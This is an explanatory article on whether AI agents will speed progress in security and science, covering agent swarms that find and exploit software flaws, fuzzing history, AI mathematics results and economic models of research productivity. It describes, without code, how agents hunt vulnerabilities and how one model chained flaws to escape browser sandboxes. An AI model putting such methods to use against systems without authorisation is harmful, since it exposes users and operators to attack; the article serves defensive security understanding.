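# Could AI agents bring a rapid expansion of progress in security and science?

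## What is claimed, and what the words mean

An AI agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) that uses tools in a loop to carry out a task of many steps by itself. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers, mathematicians and laboratory scientists began giving agents work that had taken skilled people weeks or months. Some of them, along with some economists and the heads of AI companies, now expect a rapid expansion of progress in security and science. Others expect experiments, checking and repair to limit the pace, or doubt that more results mean faster progress.

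The claim is that agents can do the long, dull searches that make up much of security work and a good deal of science, such as reading code that nobody has looked at for years, trying a known method on one more problem, or rerunning someone else's analysis to check its results. Few people have the skill for this work, and fewer have the patience. Agents have a useful amount of the skill and do not tire, and anyone who can pay for the computing can run hundreds of them at once. If a shortage of patient, skilled people held these fields back, agents remove that limit.

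Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searches large programs for flaws with a script that takes about fifteen minutes to write. For each file in a program's source code, the script asks an agent to start there, find a flaw that an attacker could use, and write a report. A second round of agents then tries to confirm each report. Thomas Ptacek, who spent 15 years finding and exploiting such flaws for a living, describes the method in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) and puts its success rate at almost 100%. By then, Carlini's team had collected 500 confirmed, serious flaws with Claude Opus 4.6.

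Mathematics has a similar case. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, gave about 4,000 open problems to a model that it had not released. On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company announced 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) reports that a result took roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results each came from one prompt to one agent. If each group settles a single problem, the model made progress on about one problem in eleven.

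*Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026), an essay on a statistics blog, gives a more modest example. Human reviewers seldom have the patience to work through another scientist's messy code, so they miss failures in it. Agents can rerun the analyses from many papers.

### Agents, flaws and proofs

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. A programmer makes an agent by connecting the model to tools, such as a file reader, a web browser or a terminal for running programs, and returning the result of each action to the model before the next one. *Agentic scientist* describes the cycle for a coding agent, which writes code, runs it and reads the error message. An agent's mistake often produces an error on the next turn, so the agent can try again, whereas a chatbot's mistake stays in the answer until the user notices it.

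A swarm is many agents working on one problem or field at the same time. The agents need not cooperate, and those that start from different files of the same program can ignore one another. Other swarms concentrate on a single question. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down, with speeds growing beyond any limit in a finite time.

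A bug is any flaw in software, and a vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use. When Carlini pointed his script at Ghost, a popular system for publishing websites, it found an SQL injection vulnerability, in which text from a visitor runs as a command in the site's database. An exploit is a working way to use a vulnerability, such as the exact text that makes the database return its contents. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists yet.

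A patch is a change to the code that removes a flaw. Usually the finder reports the flaw privately, the maker writes a patch and sends it out as an update, and users install it, though some don't. By custom the maker has about 90 days to issue the update, but this step alone may take half a year or more, according to *Security Research Lacks Scientific Significance* (2024). Reported flaws also need triage, which means deciding whether each one is real, how serious it is and which to repair first.

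Once a flaw is public, it normally receives a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), an entry in the American non-profit MITRE's catalogue of known vulnerabilities. MITRE has admitted that it can no longer keep up with the volume of reports, according to CyberScoop's *Zero days, zero order*. The yearly count of CVEs therefore depends on how fast the cataloguers work as well as on how many flaws people and agents find.

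Mathematicians can check their work with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written as code. Most other sciences have no comparable tool. The best-known proof assistant is Lean. If Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows, but a person still has to check that the code states the intended theorem, and Lean can't help judge whether the theorem matters. Many of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts came with Lean versions, and the company warned that some of the others might contain errors.

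Lean and working exploits both lower the checking cost, which is the time and money needed to learn whether a candidate result is right. An exploit either works or fails, and a computer can test it in moments. Elsewhere the cost stays high. DeBardeleben observes that a model can write a detailed scientific answer in seconds, while the measurements needed to support it may take weeks. Much of the disagreement about agents is about how high this cost is in a given field, and whether agents can lower it too.

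### Output and progress

Output means things that can be counted, such as flaws found, papers published and theorems proved. Progress means safer software or better knowledge. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the same distinction between "production" and "progress" in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They add that progress, unlike production, has no clear, objective measure.

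In security, output can rise while safety falls. Five hundred newly found flaws count as output, but they make nobody safer until programmers patch them and users install the patches, and if the finder is a criminal, they make people less safe. *Security Research Lacks Scientific Significance* contrasts the theorem of Pythagoras, still relevant after two and a half thousand years, with a vulnerability, which loses its relevance once the vendor has fixed it. That seems a little harsh on security research, since the fix leaves a sounder program behind, but it is a fair warning against counting flaws as if they were scientific discoveries.

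Counting papers can overstate scientific progress, because some papers are wrong, trivial or unread. Economists try to avoid this problem by measuring results in the world instead, such as crop yields, life expectancy or the number of transistors on a chip. They calculate research productivity by dividing the growth rate of such a result by the number of researchers. If yields grow by 2% a year with 1,000 crop scientists, and thirty years later still grow by 2% a year but with 4,000, progress has held steady while research productivity has fallen to a quarter of its earlier level. Agents make researchers harder to count, because a laboratory with ten people and a thousand agents could be counted as having ten researchers or many more. If only the people are counted, successful agents would raise measured research productivity.

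### Three meanings of "rapid expansion"

People who talk of an expansion may mean quite different things. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, a field produces 100 sound results a year and agents arrive in year 3.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | 100 | 100 | 400 | 250 | 150 | 100 | 100 |
| Lasting rise | 100 | 100 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
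| Self-reinforcing growth | 100 | 100 | 150 | 225 | 338 | 506 | 759 |

In a one-time rise, agents clear a backlog and the rate then falls back to where it was. The field keeps the 500 extra results, which may be worth a lot. The mathematician Terence Tao describes this kind of pattern when he writes that good open problems are being mined "in a non-renewable fashion", in a passage reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog (2026). *Does AI speed up research?* makes a related point about single projects. As of March 2026, agents seemed able to find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional labour, but running the same agent again did not yield another week's worth. The paper compares this to a robot that picks apples at low cost but reaches only the low branches.

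In a lasting rise, worthwhile work does not run out, and the field settles at a permanently higher rate of progress. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted something like this in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wrote that once AI amounts to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", biology and medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10, which is ten times the usual rate, sustained for at least several years.

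Growth is self-reinforcing only if the results also speed up the next round of work. In the table, each year's results make the following year 50% more productive. A rate that climbs only because funders buy more computers every year would look the same on a chart, but it would stop climbing when the funding stopped. AI research is the obvious candidate for self-reinforcing growth because its product, a better model, also does the research. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined that possibility from inside Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the change (figures quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential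 RSI in 2027*). The doubling could still be only a lasting rise. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year.

Early numbers don't reliably show which pattern is under way, and most of the evidence on agents covers only a year or two. In year 3 of the table, the one-time rise looks the most impressive and self-reinforcing growth the least, but by year 5 the order has reversed.

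### Who expects what

Ptacek, Amodei and the economics writer Noah Smith expect a rapid expansion. They argue that security and science were short of human attention and that agents can supply it. Smith makes this case in *Superintelligence is already here, today*, on his blog Noahpinion. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, expects real gains, limited by the slowest remaining step, whether that is choosing questions, running experiments or validating claims. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* also raises the concern about validation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more output without matching progress, and think AI may even widen the gap between the two.

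These people's views don't divide as neatly as the labels suggest. Amodei accepts that experiments on cells and animals cannot be hurried, and in a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace* he guesses that AI building better AI will matter less than many imagine. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that one year of AI-assisted research could rival 100 to 1,000 years of progress, but he also names computing power and institutions as limits, as EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress* reports. DeBardeleben thinks that in mathematics and parts of computer science, the whole cycle of proposing and checking can run inside a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their worry may not hold in every field. A reader could consistently agree with Ptacek about finding flaws, DeBardeleben about new drugs, and Narayanan and Kapoor about scientific journals.

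### What agents could do by late 2026

By autumn 2026, agents could do much of the research that needs only a computer. In mathematics, AI had moved from solving obscure puzzles to tackling famous questions. Besides the Navier–Stokes result, an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, which had been open for 87 years, according to a later Noahpinion essay. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, although DeBardeleben cautions that such throughput does not translate directly into scientific progress. In security, Anthropic had restricted its model Claude Mythos to security researchers by April, a step Willison thought necessary.

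The strongest models were often unreleased, so outsiders could see their results but could not run the models themselves. Use of the public tools was also uneven. In a May 2026 survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, summarised in *Agentic scientist*, 81% had tried a chatbot but only 20% had adopted a coding agent.

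## The case from security: finding flaws took patience and labour

In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, published on 30 March 2026, Ptacek predicted that within months a large share of serious vulnerability research, perhaps most of it, would consist of pointing an agent at a program's source code and asking for zero-days. He expected the change to be sudden and considered the outcome settled. Most of his argument concerns what the work had been like for people.

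Ptacek gives the example of fonts. By the 2000s, the best exploit developers were sharing details of how particular font libraries arrange their data in memory. Fonts matter to security only because browsers run font code on data supplied by strangers, so anyone who wanted to break into a browser had to learn about them. Ptacek estimates that researchers spent 20% of their time on computer science and 80% on slow puzzles like this. He bases the figures on experience rather than measurement, but few people are better placed to guess.

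People put up with the puzzles to break into browsers, which brings money and prestige. Few bother with routers, printers or the software that runs in regional banks and hospitals. A criminal who breaks into one of those may collect a ransom, but a reliable browser exploit is worth far more, so the best talent works on browsers. Ptacek concludes that a scarcity of expert attention, along with good engineering, had protected much of the world's software, and that companies had come to rely on that scarcity without noticing. Once expert attention is abundant, attackers no longer have to choose between targets.

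Ptacek thinks the task suits agents unusually well. A model's training data include vast amounts of source code and the published classes of flaw, the recurring mistakes that programmers make, such as using memory after releasing it. To find a vulnerability, a researcher looks for these patterns in code and then works out whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw and do harm. A computer can test the result, and an agent will keep searching for as long as someone pays for it. In a comment that Willison (2026) reproduced in February, Ptacek had already suggested that no problem in software engineering suits language models better.

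### How a person audits code

A person auditing a program for security flaws first establishes what the program should guarantee, for example that no customer can read another customer's orders, and finds the code that upholds the guarantee. The auditor traces that code step by step and notes anything that looks fragile, then runs the program and tries to make it reach one of the fragile places. If the program behaves oddly there, the auditor tries to turn the odd behaviour into a breach. Most leads fail somewhere along the way, and the auditor goes back a step and picks another.

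At every level auditors skip most of the code and use experience to choose what to read. Experts remember where earlier flaws turned up and can guess where a programmer might have made a wrong assumption. With unlimited time, they could trace every line of every function and would not need this sense of where to look. If a program has 10,000 files and each takes two hours to read properly, one person would need 20,000 hours, or about ten working years, to read them all. Nobody does this, but 10,000 agent runs can each read one file.

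The argument assumes that a searcher who reaches the lines of code that contain a flaw will recognise it. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, tested this in April 2026 on flaws that Anthropic's restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found. Fort works at AISLE, a company with its own system for finding flaws, so he had an interest in showing that Anthropic's model was not essential. He isolated the function that contained a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and gave it, with some context, to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted the flaw. On a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD, only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

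A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort repeated the test and published results for six models. Only one judged the repaired function safe in all three attempts, and three never did. Recognising a simple flaw is therefore easy once somebody has found the right function, but a model that also reports flaws in sound code would overwhelm its user with false alarms across 10,000 files, so a wide search needs a way to reject mistakes with little effort.

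### Why a wrong lead costs little

An auditor or agent can often check a suspected security flaw quickly by giving the program the suspicious input and watching what it does. In AI research, testing an idea for improving models usually means training one, and even a small training run takes much longer than checking a fairly intricate security flaw.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 leads in 100 are wrong. Checking the wrong ones wastes about two working days if each check takes ten minutes, but nearly two years if each takes a week. When checks are slow, an AI researcher therefore needs good judgement about which ideas to try, and a swarm of agents cannot so easily make up for poor judgement by trying more of them.

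Anthropic's own assessment in April 2026 fitted this pattern. The company said that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, yet did not seem close to replacing its research scientists, especially the senior ones. The comparison is a little lopsided, because it compares one task within security with a whole profession. Security specialists also decide how to design systems and which risks to accept. AI research also includes narrow searches, such as finding what slows down the software that runs a model, and agents might take those over just as readily.

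How easily a reported flaw can be checked also depends on its kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. A standard tool, AddressSanitizer, detects these errors as the program runs, and with its help all 112 reports that Anthropic had sent to the makers of the Firefox browser proved correct. When a login page admits the wrong person, there is no memory error to detect and the program runs normally, so someone has to know what the page was meant to do. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could often tell intended from actual behaviour, but they had no near-perfect check for flaws of this kind. The very high success rates therefore apply mainly to memory errors.

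### One run for every file

Carlini's script starts the agent on one file after another instead of relying on a sense of where to look. According to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*, it does this because an agent that always started in the same place would keep finding the same flaw. Ptacek adds that language models are partly random, so each run is another chance to find a flaw, and a new starting file sends the agent along a different path through the code.

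The February 2026 round, which produced the 500 confirmed flaws, included checks beyond the short script. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues looked for inputs that crashed a program or triggered a memory error. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked what remained, and human researchers confirmed each flaw before reporting it. For Mythos Preview, the team brought back a rough sense of where to look, to save money. The model first scores every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw, and the agents begin with the highest-scoring files.

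Carlini and colleagues report that a thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. At under $20 a run, one pass over the 10,000 files in the earlier illustration would cost less than $200,000. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview's results improved with more spending on computing. Willison (2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders must now outspend attackers on finding flaws.

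This method differs from earlier uses of chatbots because it tests the flaws it suspects. In 2025, people mostly asked a model to read a file and write a report, and many of the reported flaws did not exist. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal* describes a longer process in which one agent collects possible flaws, another tries to reach the suspect code in a running program, and another tries to make it fail, with each later agent discarding what the previous one got wrong.

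### What repetition can and cannot do

Repeated runs can make up for a low chance of success on each. Suppose that one run finds a given flaw with probability 0.05, so that it misses 19 times in 20. If fifty runs are independent, the chance that all of them miss is 0.95 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 0.08. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92.

The numbers are invented, but this is the reasoning behind running a modest searcher many times.

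The calculation fails if every run misses the same kinds of flaw. Suppose that a run has a 10% chance of finding each flaw in one half of a program's flaws, and no chance of finding those in the other half because the model never recognises that kind of mistake. The average chance per flaw is still 5%. But fifty runs will now find almost all of the first half and none of the second, which makes about 50% of the flaws instead of 92%, and a thousand runs would still find only half.

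Real runs lie somewhere in between. In *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), an agent tried to reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. It reproduced 56 in one run and 52 in another. Together the two runs covered 63 flaws, while independent runs would have covered about 79. A third attempt at the 37 failures added one more success, compared with about 20 if the runs had been independent, and further attempts added none.

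Results vary more from run to run when agents search for flaws, so a second or third run is worth paying for. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) ran one agent ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-handling library. The runs produced 243 different reports, of which 56 appeared in all ten runs and 55 in only one. Three runs recovered 76% of the total on average, and five recovered 86%. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), two runs of the same model agreed on only 35% to 83% of the confirmed flaws that either had found, depending on the model.

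More reports do not always mean more flaws found, though. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities disclosed later. The agent judged only code selected by a set of rules, and that code included just five of the 21, so rerunning the agent on it could never have found the other 16. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared models' reports with those of a conventional scanner over five identical runs. Of the scanner's findings that the models also reported, 85% appeared in every run, compared with only 14% of the models' additional reports. Some of these additional reports may be real discoveries, but each one needs triage.

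The security researcher Johann Rehberger summed up the hopeful view in February 2026 as "given enough agents, all bugs are shallow". He was adapting Linus's law, named after Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, which holds that a bug becomes easy to find when enough people look at the code. Often too few people looked, and the FreeBSD flaw sat for 17 years in code that anyone could read. Agents can be run in large numbers, but fifty copies of one model resemble each other far more than fifty people do. In *Significant raise of reports*, wtarreau (2026) noted that Linux maintainers now receive reports of the same flaw from different finders every day. Starting agents on different files helps, but it doesn't give them knowledge that the model lacks. In Embrace The Red's *Given Enough Agents, All Bugs Become Shallow*, Rehberger describes the early finds as low-hanging fruit for language models,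 though not for people, and expects better methods to find more.

### Fuzzing, the earlier automation

Automated tools could search tirelessly for flaws before AI agents existed. In 1990 Barton Miller and colleagues proposed fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to the software under test and watches for crashes. Fuzzing does not require understanding the code. Modern fuzzers track which parts of the code each input reaches and favour inputs that reach new parts.

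In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source software. Five months later it was processing 10 trillion inputs a day and had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017). By May 2025 it had helped to find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 other bugs across 1,000 projects, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* page. One episode closely resembles Ptacek's argument. Experts believed that earlier fuzzing had already found the easy flaws in ImageMagick, a widely used image program, and its offshoot GraphicsMagick. After the two programs were added to OSS-Fuzz, it found security flaws within hours and more than 425 in all, according to Gaynor's *Notes on fuzzing ImageMagick and GraphicsMagick*. Those flaws had remained because too little effort had gone into finding them.

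People still had to do much of the work. Someone has to write a harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's inputs to a particular part of the software, and code without a harness goes untested. GStreamer, which plays media files on many Linux computers, had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had two fuzzers, which reached about 19% of its code, while OpenSSL, the encryption library, had 139 fuzzers. Another flaw was in a library that came with a popular document viewer but that nobody had enrolled for testing.

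Better harnesses help, and language models have started to write them. SC Media reports that Google's models extended testing to more than 370,000 new lines of code and found 26 bugs. But one experiment cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) found that the amount of code reached grows roughly with the logarithm of testing time, so each equal gain takes several times as long as the one before.

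A fuzzer can run a line of code thousands of times without exposing a flaw in it. A division might fail for one value out of billions, for example, and the fuzzer may never try that value. An agent can read the line and work out which value would break it. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that, according to Anthropic, automated tools had run five million times. In February, Carlini and colleagues watched Claude Opus 4.6 fuzz Ghostscript, a program for handling PDF files, and read its code directly without finding any flaws. The model then read the record of past changes, noticed a security fix, and found another place that still needed the same fix.

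Fuzzers could already run indefinitely, so patience alone cannot explain what agents add. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) uses a mathematical model to separate a searcher's speed from its creativity, meaning its ability to keep finding flaws after the easy ones are gone. In the model, a simple fuzzer finds almost nothing new after a few months, while more creative searchers still find flaws ten years later, even if they work more slowly. This result follows from the model's assumptions, but fuzzing's record fits it fairly well. Ptacek's case therefore depends on agents having skill as well as stamina, and the Ghostscript and FFmpeg examples are better evidence for it than how long agents can work.

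### The objections Ptacek heard

Ptacek spent a week testing his forecast on veteran researchers, and none disputed its direction. A friend at a large software company thought flaws might become easy to find while exploits stayed hard, because modern systems surround each program with further defences. One of these is the sandbox, which confines a program so that a flaw in it does not expose the rest of the machine. Ptacek replied that for an agent, four layers of defence are the same problem four times over, and that exploits able to get through all of them would come soon.

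At the time, Claude Opus 4.6 almost never built a working exploit on its own. Eight days later Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which had combined four vulnerabilities to escape a browser's sandboxes. On Linux, it combined two to four flaws in nearly a dozen cases, giving an ordinary user full control of the machine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, mainly in building exploits. According to the review, it was less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws, since spending on the search had risen too.

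The defences still stopped some attacks. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not turn any of them into a working remote exploit. Carlini and colleagues distinguish defences that make an attack tedious from those that form a hard barrier, and expect only the tedious kind to weaken much. Ptacek was right about stacked defences that rely on wearing an attacker out. Jericho (2026), in *Vulnerability Research Isn’t Cooked; It’s Burned Beyond Recognition*, answers the objection differently, arguing that layers around a browser do not protect a company whose website lets a visitor run commands in its database.

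The person Ptacek considers the smartest vulnerability researcher he knows raised another doubt. This researcher agrees that agents will find zero-days in practically everything, but sees these as variations on published themes. Many techniques have never been written down, and agents may not rediscover them. Ptacek accepts that this leaves room for people at the very top of the field, but answers that most exploit development is not new science and that the findings with the greatest effect in his own career tended to be the boring ones. Jericho agrees, noting that professional testers still take over company networks with old, familiar methods.

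Public comments by Mozilla, which makes Firefox, about Mythos Preview give some support to the doubt. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla rated the model on a par with elite researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. This hardly matters for the safety of software, since a familiar kind of flaw does as much damage as a novel one, but it matters more to anyone who hopes that agents will add to the science of security.

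The friend at the software company also expected the most success to come from people who equip agents with specialised tools, including ones that analyse programs mathematically. Ptacek had once imagined the same thing, and was surprised that Carlini's short script worked without them. He cites *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), by the AI researcher Richard Sutton, which argued that methods using more data and computing repeatedly outperform those built on human expertise. Ptacek would still be happy to be slightly wrong about the tools, because he finds them the most exciting part of the field.

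Carlini's agents had access to ordinary debuggers and fuzzers but no instructions for using them, and AddressSanitizer did much of the checking. Tools seem to matter more for proving that a flaw exists than for suggesting where it might be. Fort goes further, arguing that the system around the model, which chooses targets and rejects false reports, matters more than the model itself.

Jericho's only doubt is about the speed. When he tried a simple version of Carlini's method with ChatGPT a couple of years earlier, none of the flaws it reported were real, and some of the files did not exist.

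## The case from science: too few researchers

Ptacek inferred the shortage of skilled attention from his own career in security. Economists have measured something similar in science and industry, using decades of records on chip making, farming and medicine. They find that keeping progress steady takes more and more researchers, so a field that stops adding people slows down.

### The same progress takes more people

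Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity was falling almost everywhere they looked, across industries, products and firms. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a computer chip to double about every two years, or grow about 35% a year. Chipmakers kept up this pace for roughly four decades by adding researchers. By the end, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

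Companies publish their research spending more often than their number of researchers, so the economists estimated the number. According to their online appendix (2019), they collected the research budgets of more than 35 multinational companies and used patents to estimate how much went on chips. In one version, they counted all of Intel's spending but only part of the budget of a conglomerate such as IBM or Toshiba, in proportion to its semiconductor patents. They then divided the spending by the average earnings of a college graduate. A company that spends $50 million in a year when graduates earn $100,000 counts as having 500 "effective researchers", even if some of the money paid for machines.

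The average graduate may have become less able as colleges expanded. If so, pay for equally able graduates has risen faster than the figures show, and the method overstates the growth in researchers. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with wages growing 1% a year faster, and again with GDP per person in place of wages. Either way, research productivity across the American economy fell by more than 4% a year between 1930 and 2015.

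American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but for most of these crops, research grew much faster than yields. Cotton is a partial exception, because its research productivity rose by about 2% a year under one of two ways of counting the research. In medicine, the number of new drugs approved each year by the US Food and Drug Administration showed little trend after 1970, while research effort rose ninefold. Research productivity fell to an eleventh of its 1970 level by 2007, then recovered to about a fifth by 2014. The economists acknowledge that counting drugs gives a breakthrough and a minor treatment equal weight.

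### Why each researcher achieves less

One explanation is that people make the easy discoveries first. If that is the only cause, research will keep getting harder no matter who does it. Other explanations involve problems with the researchers themselves, some of which might not affect AI agents.

Researchers have to learn what others have found before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every decade. The economist Benjamin Jones described this problem in his 2009 paper *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"*. Young scientists can study for longer, or they can master a narrower field and rely on colleagues to cover the rest. Jones found that inventors were making their first invention later in life, specialising more and working in larger teams.

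The average researcher may also have become less able. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, found that the share of American workers employed in research had tripled since the 1960s. If the people best suited to research mostly entered it first, later recruits were weaker. To test this, Ekerdt and Wu compared earnings and found that people who left research for other work earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that researchers close to leaving are less able than average. Ekerdt and Wu estimate that average ability fell by about 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because far more people went to college. On that figure, tripling the share of workers in research raised the total ability devoted to it by only about half. Pay is a rough guide to scientific ability, and estimates have varied. Smith, on Noahpinion, quotes a range of 37% to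 53% from Ekerdt and Wu.

Growth in the number of researchers has also slowed. Research employment in the United States rose by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 but by only 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018, according to *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022) by Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chip study. Jones thinks the world still has many potential researchers, since only one or two people in every thousand work in research. In 2016 women still made up less than 12% of American inventors, and China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Western Europe and Japan combined. But educating those people and removing the barriers they face would take decades.

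### The formula

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with one equation:

growth rate of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

A is the stock of knowledge. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists usually infer it from how much an economy produces with its workers and machines. S is the number of researchers. The constant α only scales the formula to match the growth rate in a chosen starting year.

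The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers immediately doubles the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, the growth rate rises only about 1.4 times, because some of the new researchers repeat others' work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress becomes as knowledge accumulates. If β is 3, then each time knowledge doubles, a further 1% of growth takes eight (2 × 2 × 2) times as many researchers.

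Suppose λ is 1, β is 3 and knowledge grows by 1% a year, roughly the American average for the past half-century. Keeping up that rate requires 3% more researchers each year. If the number of researchers jumps tenfold overnight and then goes on growing by 3% a year, the formula gives the following path.

| Years after the jump | Growth of knowledge per year | Knowledge compared with no jump |
|---|---|---|
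| 0 | 10% | 1.00 times |
| 5 | 4.4% | 1.31 times |
| 10 | 3.0% | 1.49 times |
| 20 | 2.0% | 1.72 times |
| 50 | 1.3% | 2.00 times |
| Long run | 1.0% | 2.15 times |

Growth is ten times as fast at first, then slows as the extra discoveries use up the easier ideas. In the long run knowledge grows at the old rate again, but its level is 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times what it would have been. This one-time rise happens slowly enough that after ten years growth is still three times the old rate, and an observer could easily mistake the faster growth for a lasting change.

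For growth to stay at 10% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 30% a year instead of 3%. A lasting rise in growth requires the number of researchers to grow faster, not just to be larger.

The effect of a jump in research effort depends heavily on β, which the economists estimate by comparing how fast research effort and results have grown. For chips, the number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades, or nearly 7% a year. Dividing that by 35% annual growth in density gives a β of about 0.2. For the whole economy, Charles Jones puts β at about 3 if λ is 1, and the alternative wage figures in the online appendix give 2.5 or 2.6. For corn, one way of counting the research gives a β of around 6. At these values, ten times as many researchers would eventually raise corn yields by less than half, but would make chips 100,000 times as dense as otherwise, if physics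 allowed it.

Ekerdt and Wu think the usual estimates of β are too high because those estimates count the falling ability of researchers as ideas getting harder to find. Ability should stop falling once the share of workers in research stops rising. Correcting for this makes their predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as fast. Under the formula, this is the same as dividing β by 1.85. A β of 3 then becomes about 1.6, and ten times as many researchers eventually multiply knowledge by about 4 instead of 2.15.

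Studies of migration suggest even larger effects. Charles Jones assumes, as in the worked example, that income rises with roughly the cube root of the number of researchers, so ten times as many researchers would eventually multiply income by about 2.15. Research on European immigration to the United States between 1880 and 1920 puts the exponent at 0.7 to 1.3, which would mean that ten times as many people eventually multiply income by 5 to 20. Jones suspects that these figures are too high for a whole country, since some of the growth in places that attracted migrants may have come at the expense of other places. He also notes that economists have done little work on measuring this exponent. The 2.15 estimate is therefore very uncertain, but a tenfold increase in researchers gives only a one-time rise in income for any β above zero.

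### Why agents might lift the limit

Smith argues in *A golden age of science is coming* (Noahpinion, October 2026) that AI removes the limit on the number of researchers. People can add agents by building more chips and data centres, whereas training a scientist takes decades. Agents also avoid much of the burden of knowledge, because they can take in a whole literature quickly and switch fields more easily than people can. They can be useful without cooperating, since each can work on a different question.

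Smith's example comes from OpenAI's research on brain disease. The company divided a dataset on the mouse brain among thousands of agents, and each agent studied the effect of disrupting a gene, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The agents reproduced findings that people had already made and added new leads. OpenAI estimated that the same work would have taken people months to a year. The speed is impressive, but the estimate assumes that people would study the disruptions one at a time, and the new leads still need laboratory tests.

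He also expects AI to shorten the time scientists spend explaining new experimental results by a factor of ten or more. His own examples suggest the gain would be limited. He says Max Planck took a couple of years to explain the spectrum of light from hot objects, and James Watson and Francis Crick took about a year to work out the shape of DNA once they had the data. Collecting data usually takes much longer, and Smith accepts that the theoretical part of the cycle is typically short. Agents would save more time in fields such as mathematics, where most of the work is reasoning.

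AI seems to be improving more slowly at open-ended conceptual research than at other skills, so Smith thinks people may remain essential for it, perhaps for a long time, although he would bet against that. He also thinks AI may eventually run into diminishing returns, and it is too early to tell how much it will raise productivity. Even if people remain essential, he expects each scientist to have far more computing and automated help.

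Amodei's argument about biology, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, depends more on the quality of researchers than on their number. He thinks a few broad techniques, such as genome sequencing and CRISPR gene editing, have driven much of the field's progress, and that biologists produce about one a year. The same people often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Many could have come earlier. For example, scientists noticed CRISPR in bacteria in the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Most of these discoveries do not depend on one another, so many very able AI researchers could look for them at once.

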